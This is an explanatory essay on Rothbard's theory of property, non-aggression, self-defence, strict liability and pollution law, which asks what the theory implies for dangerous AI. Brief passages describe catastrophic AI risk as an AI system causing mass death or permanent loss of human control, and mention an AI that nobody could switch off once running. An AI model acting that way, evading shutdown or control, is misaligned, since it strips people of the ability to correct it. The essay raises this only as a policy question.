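# Rothbard on Pollution, Risk and Aggression, and What His View Implies for Dangerous AI

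## Rothbard's theory of property and force

Murray Rothbard (1926–1995) was an American economist and political philosopher who held that the law may use force against a person only if that person has physically invaded someone else's body or property, or has begun to. He developed this view most fully in a 1982 article on air pollution. On this view, no one may use force to stop a person from merely endangering others, however foolish or callous the conduct. Rothbard had smoke, noise and radiation in mind, but his reasoning also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), whose most serious dangers are still in the future.

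Rothbard took his doctorate at Columbia University in 1956 and taught economics at Brooklyn Polytechnic and later the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. In the 1950s he attended the New York seminar of Ludwig von Mises, who deduced economics from the fact that people use scarce means to reach ends they value. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rothbard, Murray (1926-1995)*, he tried to do the same for liberty across all the human sciences, in books including the manifesto *For a New Liberty* (1973) and the moral treatise *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982). He also helped found the Cato Institute, the think tank whose journal printed the pollution article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* calls him the major voice of American libertarianism during and after his lifetime, though the ideas entered academic philosophy mainly through Robert Nozick, whom he influenced.

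Rothbard was an anarchist who called his version of anarchism anarcho-capitalism. Powell (2000), in *Markets Unlimited*, sums up its practical side as the view that private individuals, companies and voluntary associations can do whatever needs doing. For Rothbard, that included policing, courts and defence. Governments rely on taxation, which he regarded as robbery because anyone else who raised money that way would count as a robber. A society without a state would still have law, with judges, juries and arbitrators settling disputes between private parties, but no legislature would pass statutes and no agency would issue regulations.

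Asking what the law should forbid therefore means asking when people may use violence on one another. Fusillo (2026), in *Rothbard, Philosopher of Law*, a sympathetic account by a practising lawyer, defines law in these terms. Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, listed acts that most people think wrong but hardly anyone would use force against: lying, treachery, ingratitude, missing an appointment. Friends and neighbours may shun the offender. So when Rothbard concluded that an act must stay legal, he was not defending it. Someone who accepts his whole theory can still think a reckless neighbour wicked and refuse to deal with him.

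### Self-ownership and first use

Rothbard's rule about force rests on a theory of property that begins with self-ownership, each person's right to control his or her own body. Punching a man in the street violates this right, but punching an opponent in a boxing match does not, because the opponent agreed to fight.

Rothbard argued for this right in Chapter 2 of *For a New Liberty*. Human beings have no instincts that keep them alive automatically, he reasoned, so each must learn, choose ends and act on them. Violence that overrides those choices damages something people need in order to live. He saw only two alternatives to self-ownership. Either one class owns another, which treats some human beings as less than human, or everybody owns an equal share of everybody else. Under shared ownership, nobody could act without everyone else's approval, and the human race would die out. In practice,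 he added, a small group would end up supervising everyone else, which would bring back class rule.

The philosopher George Mavrodes suggested to Rothbard a further possibility, that nobody owns anybody. Rothbard answered that ownership means control, so in that case nobody could do anything. This is probably the weakest point in the argument. Matt Zwolinski, himself sympathetic to libertarianism, objected in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Reading The Ethics of Liberty, Part 4* that a person's control over his body is a fact, whereas ownership is a claim about how others ought to treat him, and the fact does not establish the claim. Rothbard's student Block (2025), in *Contra Matt Zwolinski on Murray Rothbard on Ownership and Property*, replied that Zwolinski is the one who confuses ownership with control. Whoever is right, ruling out slavery and universal co-ownership still leaves many alternatives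 to absolute self-ownership. For instance, people might have strong rights over their bodies that can be overridden in an emergency. Rothbard needed the rights to be absolute, because he allowed no exceptions for the sake of good consequences.

People also need things outside their bodies to live, so Rothbard needed a rule for owning them. His rule was that whoever first puts an unowned resource to use owns it. In an example from the English philosopher John Locke, someone who gathers acorns under a wild oak owns them without having to ask the rest of mankind first. Rothbard applied the same rule to land. A settler who clears and farms empty land has changed it by his labour, so he owns the land as well as the crop. Rothbard called this homesteading. After that, ownership can rightly pass only by gift, inheritance or agreed exchange.

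Locke wrote of acquiring property by "mixing" one's labour with a thing. Nozick objected that a man who pours his can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and does not gain the sea. Rothbard's stress on bringing a resource into use handles that example better than Locke's metaphor does, but it leaves open how much of a resource a given use entitles someone to own. That question matters for pollution, because Rothbard thought a factory could homestead the right to keep emitting smoke.

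The two axioms together imply the non-aggression principle, that nobody may start the use of force against another's person or justly held property. The owner of a body or thing decides what happens to it, so anyone who strikes, seizes or damages it without consent makes a decision that belongs to the owner. An article on Econlib compares the principle to something children learn early, that the kid who punches first is in the wrong. Rothbard is distinctive in applying the principle to governments too.

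The word "start" leaves room for self-defence. The word "justly" matters just as much, because whether an act is aggression can depend on who owns the property. If one man pulls a watch from another's wrist, a witness cannot tell whether he is stealing it or taking it back without knowing whose it is. People who reject Rothbard's account of property will therefore often disagree with him about who the aggressor was. Rothbard called non-aggression an "axiom", but an essay on the book in Reason (2014) explains that he thought it had to be derived and never meant that it was self-evident.

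### Harm and invasion

Much depends on what counts as force. John Stuart Mill held that people should be free to act as long as they don't harm others, but Rothbard thought "harm" was far too vague. *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* gives two examples. In the first, Jim is courting Susan and is about to win her when Bob wins her instead. Bob has done Jim great harm, yet no court should intervene. In the second, A does well selling razor blades until B brings out a better one, with a coating that prevents cuts, and A's business loses much of its value.

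Rothbard's answer to A was that an owner has a right to the physical integrity of his property but not to its price. The value of A's property depends on what other people choose to pay, and A never owned their money. Shoppers do gain from the better blade, but Rothbard thought this was irrelevant.

Rothbard replaced the concept of harm with invasion, a physical crossing into another person's body or property that interferes with its use. One trader can ruin another without invading anything, and so can a slanderer who destroys a reputation. Rothbard wanted to abolish the law of libel and slander because, he argued, a reputation consists of other people's opinions. An invasion can also do almost no harm, as when someone spits in a man's face or rips off his hat.

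Without the words about interference with use, the rule would condemn almost any activity, since even a speck of soot landing on an unwilling stranger would violate his rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to Peter Railton and David Sobel, who direct it at self-ownership in general. Rothbard's own example was radio waves, which cross everyone's land unnoticed. He did not count them as invasions unless someone could prove that they did damage, and he applied the same rule to invisible pollutants.

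The suitor and razor blade examples show that harm by itself cannot be the test, but they do not show that physical invasion should replace it. One could say that the law should stop those harms that violate somebody's rights. Someone who holds this view could agree that Jim had no right to Susan and A had no right to his customers, and still think that people have rights against some things besides invasion, perhaps including exposure to serious danger. The examples do not rule this out, so Rothbard has to rely on his theory of property to answer it.

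### Torts, crimes and accidents

Existing law treats a crime as an offence against the public, and the state prosecutes it. A tort is a wrong to a particular person, who as plaintiff sues the defendant for a remedy, usually money. One punch can be both a crime and a tort. Rothbard denied that "the public" or "society" is someone who could be wronged, so he proposed to fold criminal law into tort law. Only the victim, the victim's heirs, or someone who had acquired the claim from them could bring a case. If a pacifist forgave his attacker, nobody else could prosecute. Imprisonment might remain a penalty under this expanded tort law.

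Any such system needs a rule for accidents. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if he failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Under strict liability, he pays for the invasion he causes, however careful or well-meaning he was. Rothbard illustrates the difference with a stray bullet. Jones attacks Smith, who fires in self-defence, misses, and hits Brown, a bystander. Courts that follow negligence have excused defendants like Smith if they were reasonably defending themselves. Rothbard would make Smith pay Brown and let Smith sue Jones.

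Rothbard thought that if Brown had seen the shot coming, he would plainly have had the right to use force to stop Smith. He inferred that Smith was an aggressor towards Brown, whatever Smith intended. He also objected to the negligence standard in general, on the grounds that nobody can say exactly what "reasonable" means and that blameless victims go without compensation.

Strict liability is hard on people who do dangerous things only when the danger comes true. Under Rothbard's rule, a careful driver who hits a cyclist owes full damages, but a drunk driver who gets home without touching or alarming anyone owes nothing. The owner of a private road could still ban the drunk driver from it.

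### The dispute with Coase

In his 1982 article, Rothbard criticized both negligence and a school of economists, associated with Chicago, who judged legal rules by their efficiency. That school is usually traced to Ronald Coase's paper *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), and Rothbard discussed Coase together with Harold Demsetz. Suppose smoke from a railway does $100,000 of damage to a farmer's orchard, and a device costing $80,000 would stop it. If the farmer has the right to be free of smoke, the railway buys the device, because damages would cost more. If the railway has the right to emit smoke, the farmer buys the device, because it costs less than his loss. The device is installed in both cases. As Rothbard reported the argument, who holds the right makes no difference to the use of resources if bargaining costs nothing; if bargaining does cost something, the right should go wherever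 it keeps those costs lowest.

Rothbard replied that it matters a great deal to the farmer and the railway which of them pays. He also doubted that the outcome would be the same. The farmer may love his orchard so much that only $1 million would make up for its loss. If he has the right, he can get an injunction, a court order to stop the smoke, and he will not sell it for any sum the railway is willing to pay. If he doesn't have the right, he cannot raise $1 million to buy the railway off. This is a good point, but it limits the scope of Coase's result more than it refutes it. In the original example, the farmer could still stop the smoke by paying for the $80,000 device.

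Rothbard also made two more fundamental objections. He argued first that costs are subjective. They exist only in the judgement of the person who bears them, so nobody can add one person's costs to another's. If so, "social cost" has no meaning and a judge cannot minimise it. Second, even if a judge could, economists who present efficiency as a neutral standard rely on an undefended ethical premise. But if costs cannot be added, Rothbard cannot say that his own rules leave people better off on balance either. He seems to have accepted this. In *For a New Liberty* he called the productivity of free markets a fortunate result and based his case on rights.

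Rothbard declined to discuss the details of the US Clean Air Act of 1970 because such a statute forbids conduct before anyone has proved an invasion, and he regarded enforcing it against innocent people as itself an invasion. Under his approach, people who breathe smoke would have to sue and prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Conduct that might lead to an invasion

In the cases above, it is clear whether somebody has crossed a boundary. Dangerous conduct is harder to classify. When a risk leads to injury, the injury is an invasion like any other. Some risks frighten people, and tort law has long treated making a person expect an immediate blow as assault, a rule Rothbard accepted. The remaining case is pure risk, a chance of harm imposed on someone who ends up neither harmed nor frightened. For example, a builder clearing a roof at night throws bricks into a lane where people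 sometimes walk. One brick narrowly misses a passer-by, who is wearing headphones and never finds out.

Rothbard held that only invasion is wrong, but he allowed people to defend themselves against an overt act, meaning one that has begun an invasion or directly threatens an imminent one. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, self-owners likewise have a right to restrain someone who is "about to" violate their rights. The difficulty is deciding how soon and how likely the violation must be.

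AI makes this problem much worse. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Everyone is exposed to that risk, whereas the builder's bricks endangered only people in the lane. Its probability is uncertain, and well-informed people's estimates vary widely. The harm may also be irreversible, and it could leave no victim or heir alive to bring a lawsuit.

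## Threats, attempts and the overt act

Rothbard held that people may defend themselves before a blow lands, but only after the aggressor has committed an overt act. He drew this line in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* using the torts of battery and assault. Battery is the invasion of another person's body, and assault is making someone apprehend an imminent battery. Rothbard preferred "apprehend" to "fear" because a victim too brave to be frightened can still sue. Insults, vague threats about the future and mere possession of a weapon are not assault, because the aggressor must do something that makes a battery seem imminent.

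Rothbard (1982), in *The Ethics of Liberty*, wrote that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" and must take the form of an overt act. He thought a looser test would justify almost any law. Supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s had argued that drinking makes people more likely to commit crimes, so banning alcohol defended everybody else. By the same reasoning, he wrote, a government could force people to take vitamins, on the grounds that people who go without them become irritable and commit more crimes. In both examples, a long chain of chance and free choice separates the conduct from any victim. This is a good reason to require a direct connection between an act and an injury, but a weaker reason to require that the injury be close in time, since some direct dangers develop slowly.

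Several rules follow from the test. Anyone may carry a gun, because the crime is threatening or shooting people with it. A speaker who tells a crowd to burn and loot is not responsible if they do, because each of them chose to do it. But if he planned the crimes with them beforehand, he is as guilty as they are. Friends and hired guards may also repel an overt act on the intended victim's behalf.

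Once the overt act has begun, Rothbard held, the victim may respond with deadly force. He rejected the legal rule that limits people to "reasonable" force because any attack might turn out to be murderous, and he held that an owner may shoot a looter. This is hard to reconcile with *The Ethics of Liberty*, where he called a storekeeper who kills a boy for stealing bubble gum a worse criminal than the boy. He explained the difference by distinguishing defence during a crime from punishment after it. But he also held that a theft continues until someone catches the thief, so a boy running down the street with the gum is still committing one. On the article's view, then, a defender may not use any force before the overt act begins but may kill as soon as it does, which makes it important to know exactly when it begins.

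### A frown, a gun and a shopkeeper

Rothbard explained the test through a series of hypothetical shootings. Smith, who has an abnormal fear of frowns, sees Jones frowning at him from across the street, sincerely believes that Jones is about to shoot him, and shoots Jones. Rothbard held that Smith is the aggressor. A court applying negligence would agree because a reasonable man would not expect an attack from a frown, and a court applying strict liability would agree because Jones was not in fact attacking. Under both theories, if Jones instead pulls out a gun and points it at Smith, Smith may shoot him without waiting for him to fire.

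They differ in a Colorado case, *Courvoisier v. Raymond*. According to Chief Justice Hayt, men trying to break into a jewellery shop in South Denver woke its owner, Courvoisier, shortly after midnight. They got into the building and knocked at the door of the room where his sister was sleeping. He drove them out with a revolver and fired into the air, but they came round to the front and threw stones and brickbats at him. The shots brought over a policeman named Raymond, who walked towards Courvoisier calling out that he was an officer and that the shooting must stop. Courvoisier shaded his eyes, took aim and shot him. Courvoisier later testified that he had poor eyesight, was not wearing his glasses, heard nobody mention the police, and saw the man put a hand to his hip pocket.

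The trial judge told the jury to find for Raymond if he had not been assaulting Courvoisier, and they did. Rothbard approved, because whether Raymond was attacking is a question of fact and Courvoisier's state of mind has no bearing on it. The Supreme Court of Colorado reversed the judgment in 1896. Rothbard wrote that the court thought Courvoisier had acted as a reasonable man, but Hayt held only that the jury should have been allowed to consider whether the mistake was reasonable. He added that a properly instructed jury might have reached the same verdict. Rothbard and the court therefore disagreed over whether the jury should consider that question at all.

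In the last case, Smith's stray bullet hits the bystander Brown. A Connecticut court had considered such a case in *Morris v. Platt*, which Hayt relied on. The court held that a man who was justified in firing at his attacker owed nothing to a bystander he hit, because the shooting was lawful.

Rothbard argued that the frowning man and the policeman, like Brown, could each rightly have shot first in self-defence, so whoever shot him must have been an aggressor. The inference depends on his view that people may use force only against aggressors. Someone who doesn't share that view could say that Raymond was entitled to defend himself against a frightened man who couldn't see properly, but deny that the man was an aggressor.

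Rothbard's test is also less purely factual than he made it sound. Suppose the gun Jones points at Smith is unloaded. Rothbard would surely still let Smith shoot, because pointing a gun at someone is an assault. In that case, pointing a gun differs from frowning in how it looks to an ordinary observer. But an ordinary observer might also have been alarmed by a stranger who came out of a riot and reached for his hip. If a jury believed Courvoisier that Raymond did this, the gesture might count as an assault, and Courvoisier might win under Rothbard's own rule.

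### The price of acting early

Strict liability gives anyone who is unsure whether he is seeing an attack a strong reason to wait. Suppose a hundred shopkeepers each shoot a man who seems to be attacking them. All have good reason for their belief, but five are mistaken. Under a negligence rule, the five innocent men get no compensation for their wounds. Rothbard's rule makes the five shopkeepers liable, and their victims would have been within their rights to shoot back.

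Rothbard held that police who use force against a suspect must "take their chances like anyone else". He allowed them to beat a suspected murderer for information, provided they face trial for criminal assault if the suspect is not proven guilty. Similarly, a jailer who holds a suspect before trial risks a conviction for kidnapping.

A defender who uses force too soon is an aggressor, even if he guessed the other person's intentions correctly. If Smith shoots Jones for frowning, and Jones's diary later reveals a plan to kill Smith on Friday, Smith is still the aggressor, because Jones had committed no overt act and might have changed his mind.

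### Barnett's formula

For a fuller definition of an overt act, Rothbard turned to Randy Barnett, a younger libertarian then at Harvard Law School. In *Restitution*, Barnett (1977) proposed that offenders should repay their victims instead of being punished. Rothbard quoted a rule from a longer version of the essay on using force before a crime is complete. Where an attack is less than certain, Barnett wrote, people may use force only to repel an overt act. The act must be more than mere preparation that is remote from the time and place of the intended crime, and it must be "more than 'risky'". The person acting must also specifically intend a crime, and the act must go a substantial way towards bringing that crime about directly.

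Rothbard reported in a footnote that Barnett had since withdrawn the words about specific intent as an error. On the corrected view, the test is whether the action is a crime or tort. Barnett's *The Justice of Restitution* suggests why he changed his mind. He argued there that punishing people for an evil mind would make sense only if others had a right to those people's thoughts, and he found such a right morally objectionable.

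Rothbard needed the correction because Smith does not intend to hurt Brown. If an overt act required specific intent, Brown would have had no right to shoot Smith to save himself, and Rothbard had said that he obviously did.

The correction matters most for people who are reckless without being malicious. For example, two cars might be speeding towards the same pedestrian, one driven by someone who wants to kill her and the other by a drunk who has not seen her. A bystander could shoot out only the first car's tyres under the original formula, but he could shoot out the tyres of both under the corrected one, because both drivers are about to run her over.

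Suppose the drunk driver is half a mile away, weaving along a road with a few people on it. The original formula gave a clear reason to leave him alone, since he intends no crime. Without the intent condition, the only question is whether his driving tends directly and substantially enough to cause an invasion, which is a question about probability. Rothbard had rejected "risk" as a criterion because it was elastic, but here the difference between a risky act and an overt act looks like one of degree. He gave no figure for how likely an injury must be, and it is unclear whether the one-in-six chance in a forced game of Russian roulette would be enough.

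### Failed attempts

Richard Epstein, the legal scholar from whom Rothbard took much of his account of strict liability, thought the plan to fold criminal law into tort law would fail. *Crime and Tort* (Epstein 1977) examined why the two bodies of law overlap and where they should diverge. Rothbard reported that much of Epstein's case rested on attempts. Criminal courts convict people of attempted murder even if the victim comes to no harm. But Epstein argued that a failed attempt invades nobody, so nobody could bring a case under tort law.

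Barnett traced the disagreement to two of Epstein's assumptions. One was that criminal law exists to punish, which is why it requires a guilty mind. The other was that fairness between the two parties is irrelevant in a criminal case, because the state is the prosecutor. A system of restitution drops both assumptions, so Barnett saw little reason to keep crime and tort apart. Rothbard also wanted victims to bring every case, but he kept punishment, so he could accept only part of Barnett's argument.

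Barnett's direct answer was that most failed attempts include a completed lesser crime, and Rothbard called this answer conclusive. Someone who tries and fails to kill has usually wounded or threatened his victim, a failed armed robber has usually committed an assault, and a failed burglar has usually trespassed. Even an attempt that involves no contact with a person or property is an assault if the victim notices and is afraid. Barnett regarded the separate law of attempts as a kind of double counting that lets prosecutors pile up charges and then bargain them away. He was also suspicious of laws against possessing burglars' tools, and Rothbard added that such laws would always be illegitimate.

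This deals with most of Epstein's examples, but it creates a problem for Rothbard. He held that a criminal loses his own rights only to the extent that he has deprived someone else of theirs. A gunman who fires at a man's head and misses has frightened him, perhaps badly, but has not deprived him of his life. Rothbard's rule therefore allows at most a punishment proportionate to the fright. Many people would think that the gunman deserves much the same treatment as a murderer if only a gust of wind saved the victim. In *The Crime/Tort Distinction*, Simons lists among the disputed questions on the border of the two fields whether criminal law, like tort law, should vary its sanctions according to whether harm happens to occur. Rothbard's theory commits him to saying that it should. Barnett has less difficulty here because he wants only to repair losses, and he can accept that a near miss leaves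 less to repair.

### Attempts that nobody notices

Barnett and Rothbard conceded that one kind of attempt would go unpunished under their view, an attempt that violates no other right and that nobody learns about. They did not think this mattered, because no legal system can prosecute an act that nobody knows of.

A target may learn of an attempt only after it has failed. Suppose a guest falls asleep on a rifleman's lawn. The rifleman tries to kill him with a silenced gun, but misses and hits his own flower bed. The next day, the guest sees the attempt on security camera footage. There was no battery, and no trespass either, since the rifleman owns the lawn. Rothbard did say that an attempt becomes an assault if the victim learns of it and is frightened. But he defines assault as requiring awareness of a battery that is about to happen, and the guest learned of the attempt after it was over,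 so he seems to have no case.

Rothbard would certainly have let the guest shoot the rifleman if the guest had woken in time. Barnett likewise replied to Epstein that people may always repel an attempt while it is under way. But Rothbard argued in the bystander case that if the victim could rightly have shot the defendant, the defendant must have been an aggressor. By that argument the rifleman is an aggressor even though the guest slept through the attempt. Rothbard must therefore either abandon the inference from self-defence, which was his main argument for strict liability, or accept that a person can commit aggression without touching anyone's body or property and without alarming anyone.

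If he chose the latter, the consequences would extend well beyond attempted murder. After Barnett's correction, intent no longer distinguishes an overt act from other conduct. When the builder's brick narrowly misses a passer-by, the passer-by could have used force to stop the builder. If the rifleman is an aggressor, it is hard to see why the builder, whose case is one of pure risk, isn't one too.

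Other writers have tried to cover the unnoticed attempt without a separate criminal law. *Restitution and Reconciliation* treats such attempts as a standard objection to theories that base punishment on restitution. It defends such a theory, in which the offender must pay a debt and atone for a wrong, and maintains that only this approach can justify punishing unnoticed attempts. *Libertarian Rectification* redefines a tort as an imposed cost for which restitution is due, and a crime as an imposed cost that the offender foresaw. If being shot at counts as a cost, the rifleman owes his guest restitution even if the guest slept through it. A libertarian who accepts these definitions gives up Rothbard's requirement of a physical invasion and has to say which other dangers count as costs.

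The rifleman might also try again, and Rothbard's test would make the guest wait for another overt act. Barnett (1996), in *Getting Even*, set out the usual objection to preventive detention, which is that it imprisons people because of a prediction when they have committed no crime and are therefore blameless. This objection is persuasive when the prediction rests on someone's character or associates, but much less so when a camera has recorded a man trying to kill his guest.

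### How near is imminent, and who decides

In Rothbard's examples, pointing a gun is an overt act and frowning is not, but he did not say how to treat cases in between, such as loading the gun, driving to Smith's house with it, or walking up the path with one hand inside a coat. He criticised the "reasonable man" standard as vague, but "imminent" is also vague. This need not defeat his view, since every legal system has to rely on some vague words. Rothbard himself wanted courts to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and he explained that standard by what would convince a "reasonable man".

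A harder problem is that "imminent" is ambiguous. Suppose Jones buries a bomb on his own land, right beside Smith's house, with a timer set for thirty days. If "imminent" means close in time, as Rothbard's word "immediate" suggests, Smith must leave the bomb alone for most of a month, although he gains nothing by waiting. Barnett's formula suggests another reading, on which Smith may dig it up today because Jones has gone well beyond preparation and the bomb will destroy the house unless someone intervenes.

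A third reading would let people act when they reach their last chance to prevent the harm. Rothbard quoted something close to this from Benjamin Tucker, a nineteenth-century American anarchist. Tucker said that when it is hard to tell whether someone is an invader, nobody should use force against him unless the need for an immediate solution is so pressing that people must use force to save themselves. Rothbard cited the passage in support of caution and did not discuss the exception. With fists and pistols, the last chance usually comes just before the blow or shot, so the three readings mostly allow people to act at about the same time. Those times could be years apart for a nuclear weapon, or for an AI system that nobody could switch off once it was running.

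The defender must decide on the spot whether he is under attack, and a judge, jury or arbitrator reviews his decision afterwards. Rothbard's two accounts of the burden of proof are hard to reconcile. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, anyone who uses defensive force must prove that the aggression had begun. In the article, the plaintiff must prove the defendant's guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Suppose that Raymond sues and nobody can establish whether he reached for his hip. Courvoisier loses under the book's rule, because he cannot prove that he was under attack, but he may win under the article's rule, because there is a reasonable doubt about who the aggressor was. Rothbard called assault a defence, so he probably meant that Raymond must prove the shooting and Courvoisier must then prove the assault. He did not say how strong Courvoisier's proof would have to be.

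In Rothbard's stateless society, no legislature could settle in advance how soon people may act against a danger, so they would have to learn this from earlier cases. The first person to meet a new kind of danger would have no earlier case to go by. If he acted sooner than a court later thought proper, he would be the aggressor and would have to pay compensation.

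## Air pollution and proof of causation

Air pollution is the danger for which Rothbard worked out his rules in most detail. Someone who breathes a factory's fumes sees no gun or raised fist, and may not fall ill until decades later. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard held polluters strictly liable for invading other people's bodies, land or air, subject to six conditions:

1. The polluter has not already earned a homestead easement, a right to go on emitting.
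2. Visible pollution and noxious smells are aggression in themselves, but a plaintiff who complains of something people cannot see or otherwise sense must prove that it did actual harm.
3. The burden of proof is on the plaintiff.
4. The plaintiff must prove strict causality, meaning that this defendant's act invaded this plaintiff.
5. The plaintiff must prove all of this beyond a reasonable doubt.
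6. Only the people who did the deed are liable, so an employer, for instance, does not answer for an employee.

Rothbard rejected all pollution statutes, so a plaintiff who could not meet these conditions would have no other legal remedy. He also denied that anyone has a right to clean air as such, since volcanoes like Mount St. Helens also pollute the air and nobody is liable for that.

### Smoke, gases and radio waves

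Lawyers traditionally distinguish trespass, which is unlawful even if it does no damage, from nuisance, for which the victim can sue only if it does him some damage beyond the intrusion itself. Felling a tree across a neighbour's boundary is a trespass, while keeping him awake with the noise of a rolling mill is a nuisance. Courts generally treated dust and fumes as nuisances because no solid object had entered the land. Some later lawyers thought this distinction obsolete, since instruments can now measure minute particles as they cross a boundary.

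Rothbard thought a distinction was still necessary, but he based it on what the owner can sense. If A rolls his car onto B's lawn, B cannot use the space under the car. Smoke and stench also interfere with B's use of his property, because he can see, smell or touch them. Radio waves and gases that B cannot sense do not interfere with his use, even if a device could detect them, so Rothbard required proof that they cause damage. He treated low-level radiation the same way. He pointed out that everyone and everything gives off a little radiation, so banning it would mean outlawing the human race.

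In Rothbard's view, a householder whose washing turns grey with soot does not have to show that it made him ill or cost him money, but he must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the soot came from the defendant's chimney. If he also wants damages for bronchitis, he must prove that the smoke caused it. Summaries of Rothbard's view often omit this distinction. A database abstract of *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* lists proof of actual harm as a condition for any pollution claim, and Terrell (1999) reported in *Property Rights and Externality* that people have no case unless they can link the pollution to harm.

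The senses are a poor guide to danger. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell and can kill a sleeping family, while smoke from a bonfire is usually only a nuisance. Rothbard could have said that pumping carbon monoxide into someone's bedroom is an overt act, which the family may resist at once. But that argument would not cover a gas that might cause cancer in thirty years.

He also sometimes wrote as though such a gas becomes aggression only when somebody proves it is harmful. If that were so, a factory owner who knew his gas was killing people would not be an aggressor until someone else proved it. It makes more sense to say that a harmful gas is aggression from the start, and that proof determines when a court may use force to stop it.

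Rothbard had taken a harder line earlier, in *For a New Liberty*, where he wanted courts to forbid anyone to put pollutants into the air. He compared complaints about the cost to the argument that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive to grow. Bryan Caplan, commenting on the book for Econlib, objected that a total ban would cover breathing and speaking, since people don't ask permission before they breathe out carbon dioxide or make sounds. If Rothbard exempted these as trivial, a factory owner could say his emissions were trivial too.

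The 1982 article can account for breathing, because the carbon dioxide in a person's breath is imperceptible and does his neighbours no harm. It accounts for speech less well. Rothbard held that only "excessive" noise is an invasion and that people who move to an area must expect a reasonable amount of noise, although he had criticised negligence law for relying on the word "reasonable". Caplan's objection also still applies to visible smoke. Either a puff of pipe smoke over a garden fence is aggression, or a court must decide how much smoke interferes with the use of a garden.

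### The right to go on polluting

Rothbard's main example of a homestead easement is an airport surrounded by empty land. If people later build houses nearby, they cannot complain about the level of noise the airport already made, because the airport was there first and has earned the right to make that much noise. They can sue if it becomes louder. A new airport beside existing houses is liable for all its noise. In the same way, a factory that sends smoke over unused land acquires a right to emit that type and amount of smoke.

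Courts have mostly refused to recognise such rights. In the English case *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), a confectioner's mortar and pestle sent vibrations into the property next door. The doctor who owned it had no trouble with them until he built a consulting room there, ten years after he bought the land. The doctor won, but Rothbard thought the confectioner should have, because his work had come first. This seems hard on the doctor, because during those ten years he had no injury to sue over, yet on Rothbard's view he was losing the right to build a quiet room on his own land.

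An easement over invisible pollution would be even stranger, since the neighbours might not know that anyone was acquiring it. In discussing radio, Rothbard held that a broadcaster homesteads the use of a frequency, even where the waves cross other people's land, but that a court should stop the broadcasts if someone proves that they injure him. If the same limit applies to factories, an easement to emit a gas would not include a right to poison people with it.

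### Proof beyond a reasonable doubt

In most civil cases, the plaintiff wins on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning his case is more likely right than wrong. Rothbard thought being 51% sure was scarcely a better reason to use force on somebody than chance. Criminal courts require stronger proof because the penalties are harsher, but he argued that civil defendants deserve the same protection because any judgment against a defendant involves coercion.

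Terrell objected that Rothbard had not derived either the burden of proof or strict causality from self-ownership and homesteading. This is a little unfair on the burden of proof. A court that punishes an innocent person uses force against someone who has not aggressed, whereas a court that wrongly lets a polluter go only fails to stop an aggressor. The non-aggression principle therefore gives a reason to put the burden on the plaintiff. But it does not settle how strong the plaintiff's proof must be, because any court that convicts people will sometimes convict the innocent.

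Terrell's objection is stronger against strict causality. Rothbard took from Epstein the idea that liability should rest on plain statements such as "A hit B" or "A threatened B". He concluded that statistical correlation could never prove a defendant liable. He wrote that higher rates of lung cancer among smokers did not establish that smoking causes it, because many smokers never get the disease and many people who get it have never smoked. This is a bad argument, because gunshots cause deaths even though many gunshot victims survive and most deaths have nothing to do with guns.

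Rothbard also quoted a better argument from Milton Katz, who had written on lawsuits over new technologies. Suppose a plaintiff with emphysema proves that the defendant polluted the air in his home, and that such pollution often contributes to the disease. His emphysema might still have come from cigarettes. Researchers can combine statistics with experiments to establish that a pollutant causes a disease, yet be unable to tell which patients got the disease from it.

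### Thirty extra cancers

Suppose 100 people in a town would normally get a certain cancer each year. A factory begins to emit an invisible gas, and the number rises to 130. If the gas caused the increase, it has injured about 30 people, but their tumours look just like those of the other 100. For any one patient, the probability of causation, the chance that the illness came from the gas, is 30/130, or about 23%. No patient can prove that the factory made him ill, so all 130 would lose their lawsuits, including the 30 or so whom the gas injured.

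Let RR, the relative risk, be the cancer rate with the emission divided by the rate without it. Then:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR = 1 − 1/RR

In the town, RR is 130/100, or 1.3, and 1 − 1/1.3 is about 0.23.

The formula assumes that the emission caused the higher rate, rather than chance or another factor such as an influx of older residents. A town with an expected 100 cases a year would have 130 or more by chance only about twice in a thousand years, but a country with thousands of towns would have a few such clusters every year. The formula also assumes that the gas only adds cases. If it gave some people cancer at fifty who would otherwise have got it at sixty, it injured more than 30 people, and 23% is too low. Finally, the formula assumes that the patient is typical. The chance that the gas caused the cancer may be much higher than 23% for someone who has lived beside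 the chimney for decades, and almost zero for someone who moved to the town last month.

The probability of causation would reach 50% only if RR were 2, with 200 cases a year in the town instead of 100. An ordinary civil court that relied on these numbers alone would also reject the patients' claims, since 23% is well short of "more likely than not". The probability would reach 95% only if RR were 20, with 2,000 cases a year.

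The 95% figure only illustrates proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Rothbard gave no percentage, and he would have rejected the calculation anyway, because he held that "mere probability" does not prove causation. Even in a town with 2,000 cases, about 100 patients would have fallen ill without the gas, and nobody would know which ones.

If each cancer does $1 million of damage, the factory in the original example has done $30 million of damage and pays nothing. The townspeople may boycott it but not force it to close. A court could instead order it to pay every patient 23% of his loss, for a total of $30 million. Rothbard could fairly object that about 100 people would receive money the factory did not owe them, while its real victims would get less than a quarter of what it owed them.

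Rothbard's own rules may offer a way round this, although he did not discuss it. He allowed victims to transfer their claims. If all 130 patients sold their claims to one buyer, the buyer would hold every victim's claim, whichever patients the victims were. The buyer would still have to prove that the gas causes cancer and that it had caused at least some minimum number of cases. The money would no longer go to the wrong people, though a defender of strict causality might still object that the buyer cannot name a single person whom the factory injured.

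### Many polluters and many victims

Most polluted air contains fumes from more than one source. Rothbard's rule for several defendants depends on whether they acted together. Suppose three robbers attack a man. One beats him, another locks him up, and the third steals his silver buttons. Each robber owes the victim for all of the damage, because otherwise criminals could reduce their liability by recruiting more accomplices. But factories that merely share a valley are not acting together, so each owes only for the damage it caused. The plaintiff must prove how much that was, and each owner can insist on a separate trial.

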